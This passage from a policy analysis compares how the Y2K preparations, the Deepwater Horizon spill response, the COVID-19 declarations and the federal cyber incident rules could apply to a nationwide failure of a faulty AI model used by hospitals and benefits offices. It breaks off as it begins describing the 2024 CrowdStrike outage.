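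The comparison with other countries is weaker than it looks, because many of them relied less on computers, and those that started late could use American tools and experience. Some set their clocks back, which postponed the problem, and others switched to manual operation for the night. The figures for chips are harder to dismiss. Much of the fear about power and water rested on those chips, so the risk seems to have been most overstated for the failures that would have given FEMA the most work. Repairs to billing, payment and benefits software look much easier to justify.

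The Senate committee concluded that the spending had been necessary, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. Neither the committee nor Koskinen was neutral, since both had spent two years urging everyone to prepare. But Koskinen had stopped predicting disaster by November 1999, when most of the money had probably been spent. He told Congress that month that he expected the national power, telephone, financial and transportation systems to make the change successfully, according to International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999).

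### Using the Y2K arrangements for AI

A national reporting center would be useful in an AI incident with no location, but it would have to work differently from the one in 1999. If the staff assumed everything was normal until someone reported a serious problem, they would miss a model that misdirected only a dozen referrals per county. They would need to collect reports of small problems too and check whether those problems shared a supplier. They would also need information from companies, which might again want legal protection before sharing it.

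As with Y2K, owners could repair their systems while governments look after the people affected. Thousands of owners each had to find and fix their own copies of the Y2K fault. An AI company might be able to fix a faulty model for every customer at once by going back to an earlier version. This could be much faster than the Y2K repairs, but every customer would depend on one company. Until that company fixed the model, a hospital's main defense would be the ability to stop using it.

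State contingency plans may be the easiest part to reuse, because a plan for losing dispatch software works whether the cause is a date error or an AI model. The Navajo Nation's police could go back to working by hand because they knew their servers had failed. Richland's false demands for payment are closer to what a faulty model might produce, since the computer was still running and the letters presumably looked normal. A plan for that kind of failure has to include checking samples of the output and finding the people who received wrong decisions.

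But the preparations of 1999 depended heavily on knowing the date and the fault in advance. States could staff their emergency centers for one week, which they could hardly do all year. Programmers could set a test computer's clock forward and see what broke. Utah's governor told the Senate committee that the state had copied its major systems to a test site 130 miles from Salt Lake City for this purpose. Testers of an AI model can try many cases before its release, but no single setting will expose a fault nobody has thought of. Officials also had almost two years between the creation of the council and the date change, whereas a faulty software update can cause failures worldwide within hours, as one from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. An AI company could get a little warning by releasing each new version to a small group of customers first, much as Americans could see what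 failed in New Zealand, where midnight came earlier.

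## The Deepwater Horizon spill and federal command

After the Exxon Valdez ran aground in 1989, Alaska's governor asked for a federal coordinator and technical help. FEMA's director replied that the National Contingency Plan was already operating, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the plan provided both. The plan is a set of federal regulations for spills of oil and hazardous substances. It puts a federal official in charge from the start, whether or not a governor asks, and it makes the company responsible for the spill do most of the response work.

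The plan's largest test began on April 20, 2010, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. The rig sank two days later, and the well leaked until BP capped it on July 15. More than 200 million gallons of crude oil escaped, about 18 times as much as from the Exxon Valdez. President Obama made no Stafford Act declaration for the spill. The explosion might have qualified as a major disaster, but a separate federal response was already under way.

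### How the National Contingency Plan works

Congress strengthened the plan through the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. For a spill at sea, the steps are roughly these:

1. The company must report the spill immediately to a national center that the Coast Guard runs.
2. A federal on-scene coordinator takes charge. This official holds the post before any spill happens, and is usually a Coast Guard officer on the coast and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) official inland.
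3. The coordinator identifies the responsible party, normally the company that owns or operates the ship, pipeline or well. That company hires the cleanup crews and pays them.
4. The coordinator, the state and the company plan the work together, but the coordinator has the final say. If the company does too little, the coordinator can bring in other contractors, pay them from a federal fund and send the company the bill.
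5. If a spill is exceptionally severe or complicated, the federal government can declare a Spill of National Significance and appoint a national incident commander. The commander takes over communication with the public and coordinates resources at the national level.

Few federal agencies have this kind of power. FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) uses oil and chemical spills as its example of a federal agency commanding at the scene by statute. Otherwise, a federal agency commands on land under its own jurisdiction, as the Forest Service does at a fire in a national forest, or where a state or local government has handed over command. Local governments in Colorado handed over command of search and rescue during the 2013 floods.

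The system seems to work well for ordinary spills. *Coast Guard Report on Response to BP Spill*, an internal U.S. Coast Guard review, found that the service had dealt effectively with about 1,500 spills a year since 1990, but that nobody had planned properly for an offshore well that kept leaking.

On April 29, nine days after the explosion, the Secretary of Homeland Security declared the first Spill of National Significance. Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, became national incident commander. Under him, one command oversaw operations across the Gulf, and several command posts worked with local officials. FEMA sent press officers, interpreters and staff to answer questions from local groups and businesses, but it did not coordinate the response.

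Allen's title suggested more control than he thought he had. According to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, a staff paper for the presidential commission on the spill reported that he thought his center existed mainly "to deal with high-level political and media inquiries". That was close to the job the regulations described, but probably not what people on the coast expected a commander to do.

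### What governors and parishes expected

Gulf Coast officials were used to hurricanes, in which local leaders such as the presidents of Louisiana's parishes (equivalent to counties) take charge first. The National Response Framework, the federal government's general disaster guide, follows the same bottom-up order. During the oil spill, however, a Coast Guard officer could turn down a parish's request for equipment, and many of the boats and crews offshore worked for BP.

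Many of them therefore acted on their own. In May, officials in Jefferson Parish commandeered fishing boats that BP had hired but left idle. In June, commissioners in Okaloosa County, Florida, voted to protect a channel at Destin without waiting for federal approval. Parishes competed for boom, the floating barrier that keeps oil off a shoreline. BP gave Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and Florida $25 million each, which made it easier for the states to run separate efforts.

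The most expensive dispute was over a plan by Louisiana's governor, Bobby Jindal, to build long sand barriers offshore to stop the oil. Allen approved part of the plan and BP agreed to pay $360 million for it, but the barriers caught very little oil. This is one of the better arguments for giving a federal coordinator the final say, although here the federal government gave way.

The parishes had reasonable complaints too. They knew their marshes and inlets and could see boats sitting idle. The Coast Guard eventually assigned liaison officers to the parish presidents, which gave the presidents direct access to the command without putting them in charge of it.

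The official reviews disagree somewhat about how much of this was the plan's fault. Allen's account, the U.S. Coast Guard's *National Incident Commander's Report* (2010), called the plan a sound framework and noted that the Stafford Act's bottom-up model was more familiar than the oil-spill law. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2010) identified places where responders had changed the plan's structure or worked outside it, and suggested improvements. The Coast Guard's internal review also found that its preparedness for environmental crises had "atrophied over the past decade" as it took on more security work after the September 11, 2001, attacks, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Report Says Coast Guard Was Unprepared for Spill*. Many response workers did not know the established procedures.

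Better training might have helped with that, but Allen thought the two systems themselves also conflicted. The Congressional Research Service quotes his view that trying to reconcile them during a major disaster is "not a good business practice". He wanted the conflict resolved beforehand, in law, policy and doctrine. By 2023 FEMA's operational plan had an annex for oil and chemical incidents, but the two systems still have separate rules about who is in charge.

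An AI failure could easily produce the same argument, because the managers of hospitals and county offices would expect to decide where extra staff went. If nobody had agreed in advance on who decides what, governors would probably set up their own arrangements, as the Gulf states did.

### How PPD-44 chooses a lead agency

Most kinds of incident have no equivalent of the National Contingency Plan. Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), which Obama signed in November 2016, is the main guidance for those incidents when they need a coordinated federal response but get no Stafford Act declaration. The president can name a lead federal agency under PPD-44, or the agencies involved can agree on one. The lead agency appoints a senior official who sets objectives, looks for gaps in the response, coordinates with states and companies, and speaks to the public. Cyber incidents have a separate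 directive, PPD-41.

Earlier incidents had shown why something like this was needed. During the 2001 anthrax attacks, the Capitol Police managed the response in the Senate for the first couple of days without a formal command structure. The Capitol Police Board then hired an outside consultant as incident commander. In 2003 President George W. Bush issued Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), which made the Secretary of Homeland Security the main federal official for domestic incidents, but the secretary could not give orders to other departments. In the 2009 flu pandemic, the secretary was the public spokesperson while the Department of Health and Human Services had the legal powers, which caused coordination problems.

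Robert Roller, a FEMA planning chief, wrote in Domestic Preparedness that the lesson was to give the lead to the agency with the most statutory authority over the type of incident. This is sensible when one agency is the obvious choice, as it was in February 2023, when a Norfolk Southern freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio. The EPA had clear authority and led the federal environmental response. FEMA sent a team to help with coordination, and staff went door to door checking on families. President Biden later refused the state's request for a major disaster declaration, but by then the federal government had been helping for months.

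It is much less clear what happens when no agency has authority over the cause. In the case of the faulty model from the first section, the Department of Health and Human Services would know about the hospitals, and the Department of Agriculture would be responsible for food benefits. The Secretary of Homeland Security could also have a claim to lead, because HSPD-5 gives that secretary a coordinating role whenever more than one federal agency is substantially involved. According to FEMA's plan, federal authorities in novel incidents may be "overlapping, complicated, and/or uncertain", in which case the president may choose one lead agency.

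Choosing a lead agency under PPD-44 would settle who coordinates the response, but not who can order a repair. The directive creates no new authority, and every other agency keeps its own powers and duties. The choice would therefore not let anyone order the developer to withdraw the model if nobody could do so before.

PPD-44 also leaves funding to other laws. After a Stafford Act declaration, FEMA can assign work to other agencies and pay for it from the Disaster Relief Fund. Without one, an agency that wants FEMA's help normally has to reimburse it under the Economy Act, which lets federal agencies buy services from each other. The Department of Health and Human Services did this in 2021, when FEMA helped it shelter children who had crossed the southern border alone. That arrangement brings federal staff to the scene, but it does not pay a county for its caseworkers' overtime. To cover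 that, a lead agency would need another program or new money from Congress.

FEMA can also reduce its help if it needs the staff for its own legal duties, which could well happen. At the start of the 2025 hurricane season, only 12 percent of its incident management workforce was available, according to GAO figures that the Congressional Research Service cites, and FEMA still had 710 open declarations.

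PPD-44 was apparently still in force in mid-2026, though its future is uncertain. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) listed it and HSPD-5 for review and possible revision or repeal. Recommendations were due in November 2025 and were supposed to draw on the findings of the president's FEMA council, but the council did not publish its final report until May 2026. In June 2026 the Congressional Research Service still described PPD-44 as current guidance, and no public replacement seems to have appeared since.

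### BP and an AI developer

An AI developer is most like BP in having expertise that the government lacks. The federal government had no equipment of its own for capping a well a mile under the sea. When people demanded that the government push BP aside, Allen asked who would replace the company. A federal agency would be in much the same position with a faulty AI model, because the developer has the earlier versions, the records of what changed and the engineers who understand them.

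However, an AI developer could repair a fault much faster than BP, which took almost three months. If the developer knows about the fault and wants to fix it, federal command may add very little. Federal command would be more useful if the developer denied the fault, or if the new version harmed some customers while others needed it. Neither the developer nor a federal coordinator could recall a model that people had downloaded and were running on their own computers.

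A coordinator would also need a way to check the company's claims. The first official estimate of the Deepwater Horizon leak was 1,000 barrels a day, a figure that seems to have come from BP. Government scientists eventually concluded that the well had initially leaked about 62,000 barrels a day. Even an honest AI company could underestimate how many bad decisions its model had made, because many of the results would be in its customers' records.

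#### Power to direct the company

Federal water pollution law allows the president to direct a private company's work to remove an oil spill, and the on-scene coordinator uses that power. The government has similar powers over other hazardous substances. After the East Palestine derailment, the EPA ordered Norfolk Southern to clean up the contamination. If the railroad refused, the agency could do the work itself and seek up to three times the cost.

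The federal government does not appear to have a general power to order an AI developer to withdraw or repair a model, though some narrower powers could help. The Food and Drug Administration can order the recall of a dangerous medical device, which may include software, but a tool that sorts benefit applications is not a medical device. A court could order a company to stop doing something, but a state would first have to find a law the company had probably broken. Government agencies can stop using the model, but this protects only their own clients.

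The clearest recent assertion of federal control does almost the opposite. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a June memorandum requires departments to ensure that nobody can, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system that US forces depend on. It applies to national security systems, not hospital systems. But if the armed forces and hospitals used the same model, the developer might need permission to change the military's copy but not to repair the others.

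#### Liability

The 1990 act makes the responsible party liable for cleanup costs and damages without proof of negligence, with a few exceptions, such as an act of war. It also covers some losses that FEMA's damage assessments leave out. A fisherman can claim lost income, and a county can claim the extra cost of public services it had to provide because of the spill. For an offshore well in 2010, the law normally limited liability to all cleanup costs plus $75 million in damages. BP said it would not rely on that limit and, under pressure from the White House, agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims.

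AI has no obvious federal equivalent. A person injured by a faulty model can sue under ordinary negligence or product liability law, but may have to prove which company was at fault. A county benefits office may have a contract with a software supplier rather than the model's developer, and that contract may limit what the office can recover. A pharmacist who loses a month's sales could find it even harder to recover the money, because courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses from people who had no contract with the company.

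The oil law also makes it easier to decide who must act first. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP, Transocean (the rig's owner) and the contractor Halliburton spent years arguing in court over their shares of the blame, but BP still had to start work at once. In an AI failure, the developer might blame the supplier that built the queue, and the supplier might blame the hospital's settings. Without a rule that identifies a responsible party in advance, each could wait for the others.

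#### Money before the lawsuits

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund lets a federal coordinator start responding to a spill before the responsible company pays. Congress funded it mainly through a tax on oil, and the government tries to recover what it spends from the company. In 2010 the fund could pay up to $1 billion for a single incident. It can also pay some claims that the company refuses or fails to settle.

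No comparable fund seems to exist for AI failures, although a failure that counts as a cyber incident may qualify for other help. The Disaster Relief Fund could pay for some protective work, but only after an emergency declaration. A tax on AI companies could finance a separate fund. It would most help hospitals and counties that have to pay for extra staff immediately and would otherwise wait years for a court to decide who owes them the money.

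## COVID-19 and declarations for every state at once

In the spring of 2020, every state asked FEMA for help with the same incident at the same time, a situation officials had worried about before Y2K. COVID-19 reached the United States from abroad in January and soon had no single location. On March 13 President Trump declared an emergency for the whole country without waiting for a governor to request one. Within a month, every state also had a major disaster declaration.

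### Section 501(b) and its earlier uses

Trump used Section 501(b) of the Stafford Act, an exception to the rule that a governor or tribal leader must first request a declaration. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the president can act alone if the "primary responsibility for response rests with the United States". The emergency must involve a subject over which the Constitution or federal law gives the federal government "exclusive or preeminent responsibility and authority". The president must consult the governors of affected states if practicable, but does not need their agreement.

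Presidents had rarely used this power before 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Emergency Declarations for Attacks on Federal Property* (2021) gives three earlier examples. President Clinton declared an emergency on April 19, 1995, the day a bomb wrecked a federal office building in Oklahoma City. President George W. Bush did the same the day after the September 11 attack on the Pentagon, and again in 2003, when the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas and Louisiana. After each attack, the emergency declaration let FEMA send search and rescue teams immediately, at full federal expense, and a major disaster declaration within ten days brought aid for households.

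All three incidents involved federal property, so they fit the narrow reading that FEMA's lawyers had given Section 501(b) in 1999. COVID-19 did not fit that reading, and in his *Letter to Federal Agencies on an Emergency Determination*, Trump relied instead on the subject of the emergency. He wrote that only the federal government could coordinate the response to a pandemic of this size, "caused by a pathogen introduced into our country". He cited federal authority over borders, foreign relations, and interstate and foreign commerce, and a law that lets the federal health department act to stop diseases entering the country or spreading between states. He also noted that 32 states had already declared their own emergencies.

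This argument was plausible but not conclusive. Governors and mayors closed businesses and schools under state and local law, so federal authority over the pandemic was certainly not exclusive, and its preeminence was debatable. But few people had much reason to object, because the declaration offered the states money and took no powers from them.

The emergency declaration authorized aid only for emergency protective measures, including testing sites, temporary hospitals, emergency medical care and protective equipment.

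### Major disasters in all fifty states

In the same letter, Trump encouraged governors to request major disaster declarations and promised to consider the requests quickly. He had already concluded that the disaster was severe enough nationwide to make such requests appropriate, which largely settled the question a damage assessment is supposed to answer. New York received the first declaration on March 20, and Wyoming became the last state to receive one on April 11. By April 21 there were 56 declarations, including those for the District of Columbia and five territories, according to NRDC's *FEMA Takes on COVID-19*. Three tribes later received their own.

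All the states therefore got their declarations in less time than a single request has typically taken in Trump's second term. In a national emergency, requiring a request from each governor adds very little delay when the president has practically agreed to it in advance.

The COVID-19 declarations were also the first major disaster declarations for an infectious disease. In 2000, President Clinton declared only emergencies for the West Nile virus in New York and New Jersey, and the aid helped pay for mosquito control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stafford Act Assistance for Public Health Incidents* (2021). During the swine flu pandemic, Liu (2009) reported in *Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster* that most agreed a president could declare an emergency for pandemic flu, but it was an open question whether the flu could also be a major disaster.

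Whether a disease qualifies depends on the meaning of "natural catastrophe". The definition introduces its examples with "including", which suggests that the list is incomplete and could include a disease. But every example is a kind of weather or a movement of earth or water. President Trump, and later President Biden, took the broader view when they approved the requests. Congress seems to have accepted it too, since it later added help with funeral costs to the same declarations.

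Lee, Horn and colleagues (2022), in *FEMA's Role in the COVID-19 Federal Pandemic Response*, warned that a future administration could return to a narrower reading. They cited FEMA's refusal to treat Flint's contaminated water as a major disaster. But Flint's contamination was man-made, so the refusal is probably a better guide to how FEMA would treat an AI failure than to how it would treat the next pandemic.

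Other parts of the process also didn't fit a pandemic. FEMA's rules normally give states and localities six months to finish emergency work, but the government agreed to pay for more than two and a half years of pandemic work. Assessors had no damaged buildings to inspect, and a list of affected counties would have included every county in the country.

At first the major disaster declarations added little to the emergency declaration except crisis counseling. They became much more important in August 2020, when Trump used them to pay extra money to people who were receiving unemployment insurance. These payments cost about $40 billion, and by the end of 2021 FEMA had spent about $90 billion from the Disaster Relief Fund on the pandemic. The legal basis for the payments was a provision for "other needs" that typically covers things like damaged belongings and funerals. Because an emergency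 declaration can include the same kind of aid, a president might try something similar after an AI failure that caused people to lose income, though this would stretch the provision and be expensive.

### From the health department to FEMA

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) led the early response, in line with the government's pandemic plans and PPD-44, the directive on incidents without a Stafford Act declaration. On March 4 FEMA said it was not preparing for a declaration, and Trump's letter nine days later kept HHS as the lead federal agency. But on March 18 Trump and Vice President Mike Pence told FEMA's administrator, Peter Gaynor, that his agency would take over. Governors heard about the change on a video call the next day.

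The main federal pandemic plan, from 2018, did not provide for FEMA to take this role, according to FEMA's *Pandemic Response to Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (2021), the agency's assessment of its work up to September 2020. An HHS exercise in 2019 had also found that the government had no good way to coordinate its agencies in a pandemic. Eight HHS task forces moved to FEMA's national coordination center, where some duplicated the work of existing teams. The task forces' roles remained undefined for two or three weeks. Some staff had seen only the announcement of March 13 and did not know that the lead agency had changed.

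Senior officials told FEMA's reviewers that the lines of authority were clear, but lower-level staff described conflicting orders. The staff accounts are more convincing because people outside the federal government were confused too. Lee and colleagues quote a local health official who told the GAO that the early federal response was "incoherent, confusing, and uncoordinated". California's emergency services director was less critical, telling Congress that FEMA had done the best it could given how late it took over.

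The law did not require the change. In 2000 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had led the response to West Nile virus while the emergency declarations were in force. But by mid-March 2020 much of the federal work was finding and moving supplies, which FEMA does more often than HHS. HHS took the task forces back in June, partly so that FEMA could prepare for the hurricane season. An agency leading the response to an AI failure under PPD-44 could lose the lead just as suddenly if the president declared an emergency partway through.

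### Competing for the same supplies

In most disasters FEMA has plenty of supplies and moves them from unaffected areas to affected ones. In March 2020 almost nobody could count on being unaffected, and every level of government wanted the same masks, gowns and ventilators. States went to private suppliers as well as FEMA and often bid against each other. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, compared buying a ventilator to bidding on eBay against every other state and complained that FEMA was bidding too.

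FEMA received 8,973 requests for resources by October 2020, compared with 2,068 in all of 2019. Some states asked for 60 days of supplies when the country was struggling to provide enough for a week. Some states appealed directly to the White House when they were unhappy with their FEMA regional office's answer.

The requests were also a poor guide to what states needed. *Lessons Learned from FEMA's Initial Response to COVID-19* (2021), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, found that 9 percent of the requests from January to March were duplicates. One state had asked for 6 million N95 masks. FEMA approved 4.5 million and recorded the delivery of 1.4 million, but officials could not tell the auditors what had happened to the rest. Poor training and weak software controls caused many of these errors. The shortage probably inflated requests too, because a governor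 who expects to receive only part of a request has reason to ask for more.

Mutual aid had a similar problem. A state with spare ventilators in April might need them in June, so lending them was risky. Some lending still took place because the virus did not peak everywhere at once. Oregon sent 140 ventilators to New York in April. In July and August, cases were stable or falling in coastal states but rising in more of the middle of the country. FEMA's office in the Northwest set up a website to match people who needed protective equipment with available supplies. It had more than 5,200 visits from across the country in under seven weeks.

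### How FEMA allocated ventilators and protective equipment

FEMA and HHS set up the Unified Coordination Group to settle conflicts over scarce resources. The group, which was much like the panel FEMA had planned for Y2K, consisted of FEMA's administrator and three senior officials from HHS and the CDC. It met daily from March 20 to June 2. When allocating resources, its members considered each area's cases and deaths, its available intensive care beds and ventilators, and how many vulnerable people lived there.

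Ventilators were the hardest test.

| | Ventilators |
|---|---|
| Ready in the federal stockpile, March 2020 | 16,600 |
| Requested from March 16 to 31 | 133,239 |
| Reported nationwide on May 12 | 106,069 |
| In use nationwide on May 12 | 29,192 |

The requests in the second half of March totaled eight times the stockpile. From April 1, FEMA required states and tribes to report with each request their current supply, how full their hospitals and intensive care units were, and whether they could open more intensive care beds. By mid-April the expected shortage had clearly not arrived. On May 12 only one jurisdiction was using more than half of its ventilators.

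The rule was sensible, and it must have made inflated requests harder to justify. But need also fell for other reasons, such as doctors finding that many patients did better with less invasive help. FEMA never faced a shortage as bad as the one it had feared, so it is hard to know how well the method would have worked in one.

The shortage of protective equipment was real and lasted much longer. FEMA built an algorithm, the Resource Allocation Tool, that combined states' requests with health data and information about private supplies. FEMA considered the tool a success, although some staff in its coordination center did not know it existed. DHS OIG found that FEMA had documented how it allocated ventilators but not how it allocated protective equipment, so a governor whose state received fewer masks than a neighboring state would have had trouble finding out why.

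FEMA also tried to increase the supply through Project Airbridge. Over three months, it paid for 249 flights that brought medical supplies from factories abroad, mostly in Asia, in about five days instead of 30 to 45 by sea. Private distributors owned the supplies and had to send at least half of them to places that the government identified as hot spots. They could sell the rest to their other customers as usual. The flights carried more than 1.7 billion items, but over 80 percent of these were gloves and only about 1.8 million were N95 masks, less than a third of the number that one state had requested in March.

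### What states and localities still did

Even under the national declarations, the response was "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported", as DHS OIG described it. FEMA describes its response to a hurricane the same way. Hospitals and local health departments tested and treated patients. FEMA sent most of its supplies to the states, which passed them on to hospitals, nursing homes and local governments. At the peak of the response, more than 40,000 National Guard troops were working on it, paid by the federal government but under the command of governors.

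Vaccination worked much the same way. The federal government bought the vaccines and opened several dozen mass vaccination sites, but most people got their doses from pharmacies, clinics and sites run by states or localities. FEMA reimbursed much of what the states and localities spent. States and localities also used federal money for programs that the federal government had not planned. California, for instance, put homeless people in hotel rooms to keep them from catching the virus in crowded shelters.

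Staff in FEMA's regional offices already knew state officials, so they had a better idea than headquarters of what each state needed. The regional offices could also split large shipments into smaller kits for nearby areas. But the regions did not always apply the rules the same way. Lee and colleagues report that many applicants were frustrated when regions made different decisions about which costs FEMA would pay. The GAO recommended clearer national rules and more training.

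The pandemic is good evidence that local and state agencies matter even when an incident does not begin in any one locality. Those agencies dealt with the pandemic's effects, which were local because patients had to go to a hospital in a particular town. People who missed appointments or lost benefits because of a faulty AI model would also need help in a particular place.

### How an AI failure would differ

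Officials had more time to respond to the pandemic than they might have in an AI failure. Almost eight weeks passed between the first known US case and Trump's declaration, which many people thought was too slow. A faulty model could do most of its harm within days. The president can declare an emergency that quickly, as Clinton did after the Oklahoma City bombing, but has to know about the emergency first.

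Patients were also easier to count than an AI model's wrong decisions would be. Testing was patchy at first, but hospitals knew how many beds and ventilators were in use, so FEMA could require those figures from April 1. A benefits office does not know how many people its AI model has wrongly rejected until someone rereads the files. If FEMA used a similar rule after an AI failure, the states that checked their files first might appear worst affected and get the most help.

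When COVID-19 arrived, every state had a health department with infectious disease expertise and legal powers to respond. States have no standard equivalent for AI. Stienstra and colleagues note that some state emergency management agencies also handle cybersecurity, which could help with some AI incidents, but a cybersecurity team may know little about why a model is putting urgent patients at the bottom of a queue.

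The legal case for a Section 501(b) declaration would probably be weaker too. Trump could point to a federal law on the spread of disease between states, but no similar law gives the federal government the main responsibility for AI failures. A president could argue that a model sold in every state is a matter of interstate commerce, but there is good reason to doubt that argument because it would cover almost any product sold nationwide. The case would be stronger if a foreign government had caused the failure or if the model ran a federal program such as Medicare. In other cases, the president could avoid the question by inviting governors to request emergency declarations, as Trump did with major disasters.

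Federal allocation would also be harder if states were short of people rather than equipment. FEMA could fly in gloves and pay companies to make more ventilators, but nobody can quickly train thousands of caseworkers or ambulance dispatchers. A faulty update can also reach every state on the same morning, so there may be no state that is past its peak and able to lend staff to another, the way Oregon lent ventilators to New York.

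A data-sharing arrangement from 2020 might work better for AI. Early in the pandemic, FEMA had little information about private hospitals' supplies. It got much of the information it needed from six companies that distributed about 90 percent of the country's protective equipment and medical supplies. In late March, after the pandemic had spread across the country, the companies agreed to share detailed data, and the Justice Department checked the agreement against antitrust law. A few AI developers might similarly be able to show which customers were using a faulty model and when each received it. In its assessment, FEMA recommended negotiating access to data before a disaster, which would be especially useful for an incident that might be over in a week.

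## The cyber incident declaration and the CrowdStrike outage

In June 2012 FEMA held a three-day national exercise about a cyberattack with physical effects. DHS's *National Level Exercise 2012 Private Sector Participant Guide* (2012) describes it as the first national-level exercise to simulate a cyber event. The scenario centered on information technology, communications, water and mass transit, and states in the Northeast, the mid-Atlantic and the Midwest took part. Officials had to coordinate computer repairs with the response to physical damage and decide who would get scarce resources.

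Monica Giovachino and Sarah Tidman of the research organization CNA reported in Domestic Preparedness that the exercise left it unclear when and how officials could use Stafford Act aid. Staff at the federal cybersecurity center also had trouble linking several incidents to each other. They would face the same problem if a faulty AI model caused a few odd cases in each county, and the clues would probably be weaker.

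FEMA's *National Preparedness Report* (2015) identified a similar difficulty with large events that never received a Stafford Act declaration, including the Ebola epidemic, the arrival of more than 57,000 unaccompanied children at the southern border in 2014, and the Deepwater Horizon spill. Federal coordination arrangements are available without a declaration, but many people had assumed they required one. Agencies with little experience of coordinating others suddenly had to do it. States and territories also rated cybersecurity the weakest of their 31 capabilities. Their cybersecurity ratings had fallen in 2014, although nearly 90 percent of states and territories called it a high priority.

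A 2016 directive divides the federal response to cyber incidents among agencies. A 2021 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security release money and technical help for these incidents without waiting for a governor to ask.

### How PPD-41 divides the work

President Obama signed PPD-41 in July 2016, a few months before PPD-44, the directive for most other incidents without a Stafford Act declaration. PPD-41 separates the response into four kinds of work:

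- Threat response means investigating the attackers and stopping them. The Justice Department leads it, mainly through the FBI.
- Asset response means helping victims protect and restore their systems, and finding others at risk. The Department of Homeland Security leads it, now through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
- Intelligence support means working out what the attackers can do and what they want. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads it.
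- The affected organization manages its own recovery. If it is a private company, the government normally stays out of this part but keeps itself informed.

For a significant cyber incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Each agency still leads its own part, so there is no single lead federal agency of the kind PPD-44 provides for. This suits a ransomware attack on a hospital, because FBI agents can look for the attackers while CISA helps the hospital recover its files. But none of the four kinds of work covers patient care, so if the hospital has to turn ambulances away, the county, the state and the federal health department deal with that under their usual arrangements.

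The details are in the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, which dates from 2016. CISA (2023) expected to publish a new version by the end of 2024, but its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), released that December, was only a draft for public comment. The comment period has closed, but no final version seems to have appeared, so the 2016 plan is apparently still current. It predates both CISA, which Congress created in 2018, and the 2021 declaration law.

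The reporting rules are also unfinished. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many organizations in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyber incidents to CISA, which has proposed a deadline of 72 hours. The requirement takes effect only with a final rule, which was still awaiting White House review on November 10, 2026, as Mascellino reported in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). Until the rule is in force, CISA has to rely largely on voluntary reports.

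### Declaring a significant incident

Congress created the significant incident declaration in the infrastructure act of November 2021. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the Secretary of Homeland Security makes the declaration in consultation with the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The secretary cannot delegate the decision and must find that

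1. a specific significant incident has occurred, or is likely to occur imminently; and
2. the resources otherwise available, apart from a special fund, are probably not enough for an effective response.

A governor could urge the secretary to act, but the law does not require a request, a damage assessment, or a list of affected counties.

An incident is significant if it causes, or is likely to cause, demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. The definition excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. It includes "a group of related incidents", so the secretary can add up harm from many places, which FEMA never does with the per capita indicator.

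After a declaration, CISA's director must coordinate the technical help that federal agencies give to victims. The director must also work with emergency management agencies at every level of government, and with companies, states and police forces where appropriate. The declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it as often as necessary. The secretary must notify Congress immediately, publish the declaration in the Federal Register within 72 hours, and send Congress a full report within 180 days. The published notice cannot name any affected person or private company.

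| | Emergency declaration | Significant incident declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes it | The president | The Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Governor's request | Usually required | Not required |
| Where it applies | Designated areas, usually counties | The law sets no boundary |
| Main help | Federal staff and supplies, emergency protective measures, some aid to households | Technical help, and grants for equipment, software and contract technicians |
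| Source of money | Disaster Relief Fund | Cyber Response and Recovery Fund |

The declaration gives the secretary no new power over private companies. Congress described the help in the U.S. Code as "voluntary assistance", so a hospital can turn it down. The law doesn't let the secretary or CISA order a software company to withdraw an update.

### The Cyber Response and Recovery Fund

The fund pays for CISA's coordination and for direct help to governments and private organizations. Examples in the U.S. Code include fixing vulnerabilities, analyzing malware and searching networks for intruders. CISA can also make grants to replace hardware and software or to hire contract technicians. The secretary can use the fund before any declaration to arrange standby contracts with cybersecurity companies.

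All of this would help a hospital restore its computers. It is much less clear whether the fund could pay caseworkers to reread benefit files, because caseworkers are not technical staff. But the law introduces its examples with "such as", so it could be argued that other kinds of work, including theirs, are covered.

The 2021 act provided $20 million a year from 2022 to 2026. The department's inspector general receives 0.25 percent of that, which leaves $19.95 million in each installment, according to OpenOMB's *Cybersecurity Response and Recovery Fund*, a copy of a federal budget filing. The five installments total $99.75 million.

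The secretary does not appear to have made a declaration, and the best official evidence is that the fund has gone unspent. In September 2025 OMB (2025), the White House budget office, approved a filing that carried the whole 2023 installment into the next fiscal year. Filings on OpenOMB show the same for the 2022 and 2024 installments. These balances appear to be estimates, and a secretary could make a declaration without spending anything, but one who had just found other resources insufficient would have strong reason to use the fund. No declaration seems to have appeared in the Federal Register either, including since those filings.

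An earlier filing on OpenOMB shows that in 2022 the budget office withheld the fund's money pending the department's plan for running the fund. Later filings drop that condition, so the department presumably submitted the plan.

The money is available until September 30, 2028. The secretary's power to make declarations expires on November 15 of that year, according to the U.S. Code. Unless Congress adds money or changes the dates, the secretary will still be able to make declarations in the last six weeks but will have no money in the fund.

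### The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024

The security company CrowdStrike came closer than the Y2K fault did to disabling computers in every state on the same morning. Its Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, it does this partly from the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

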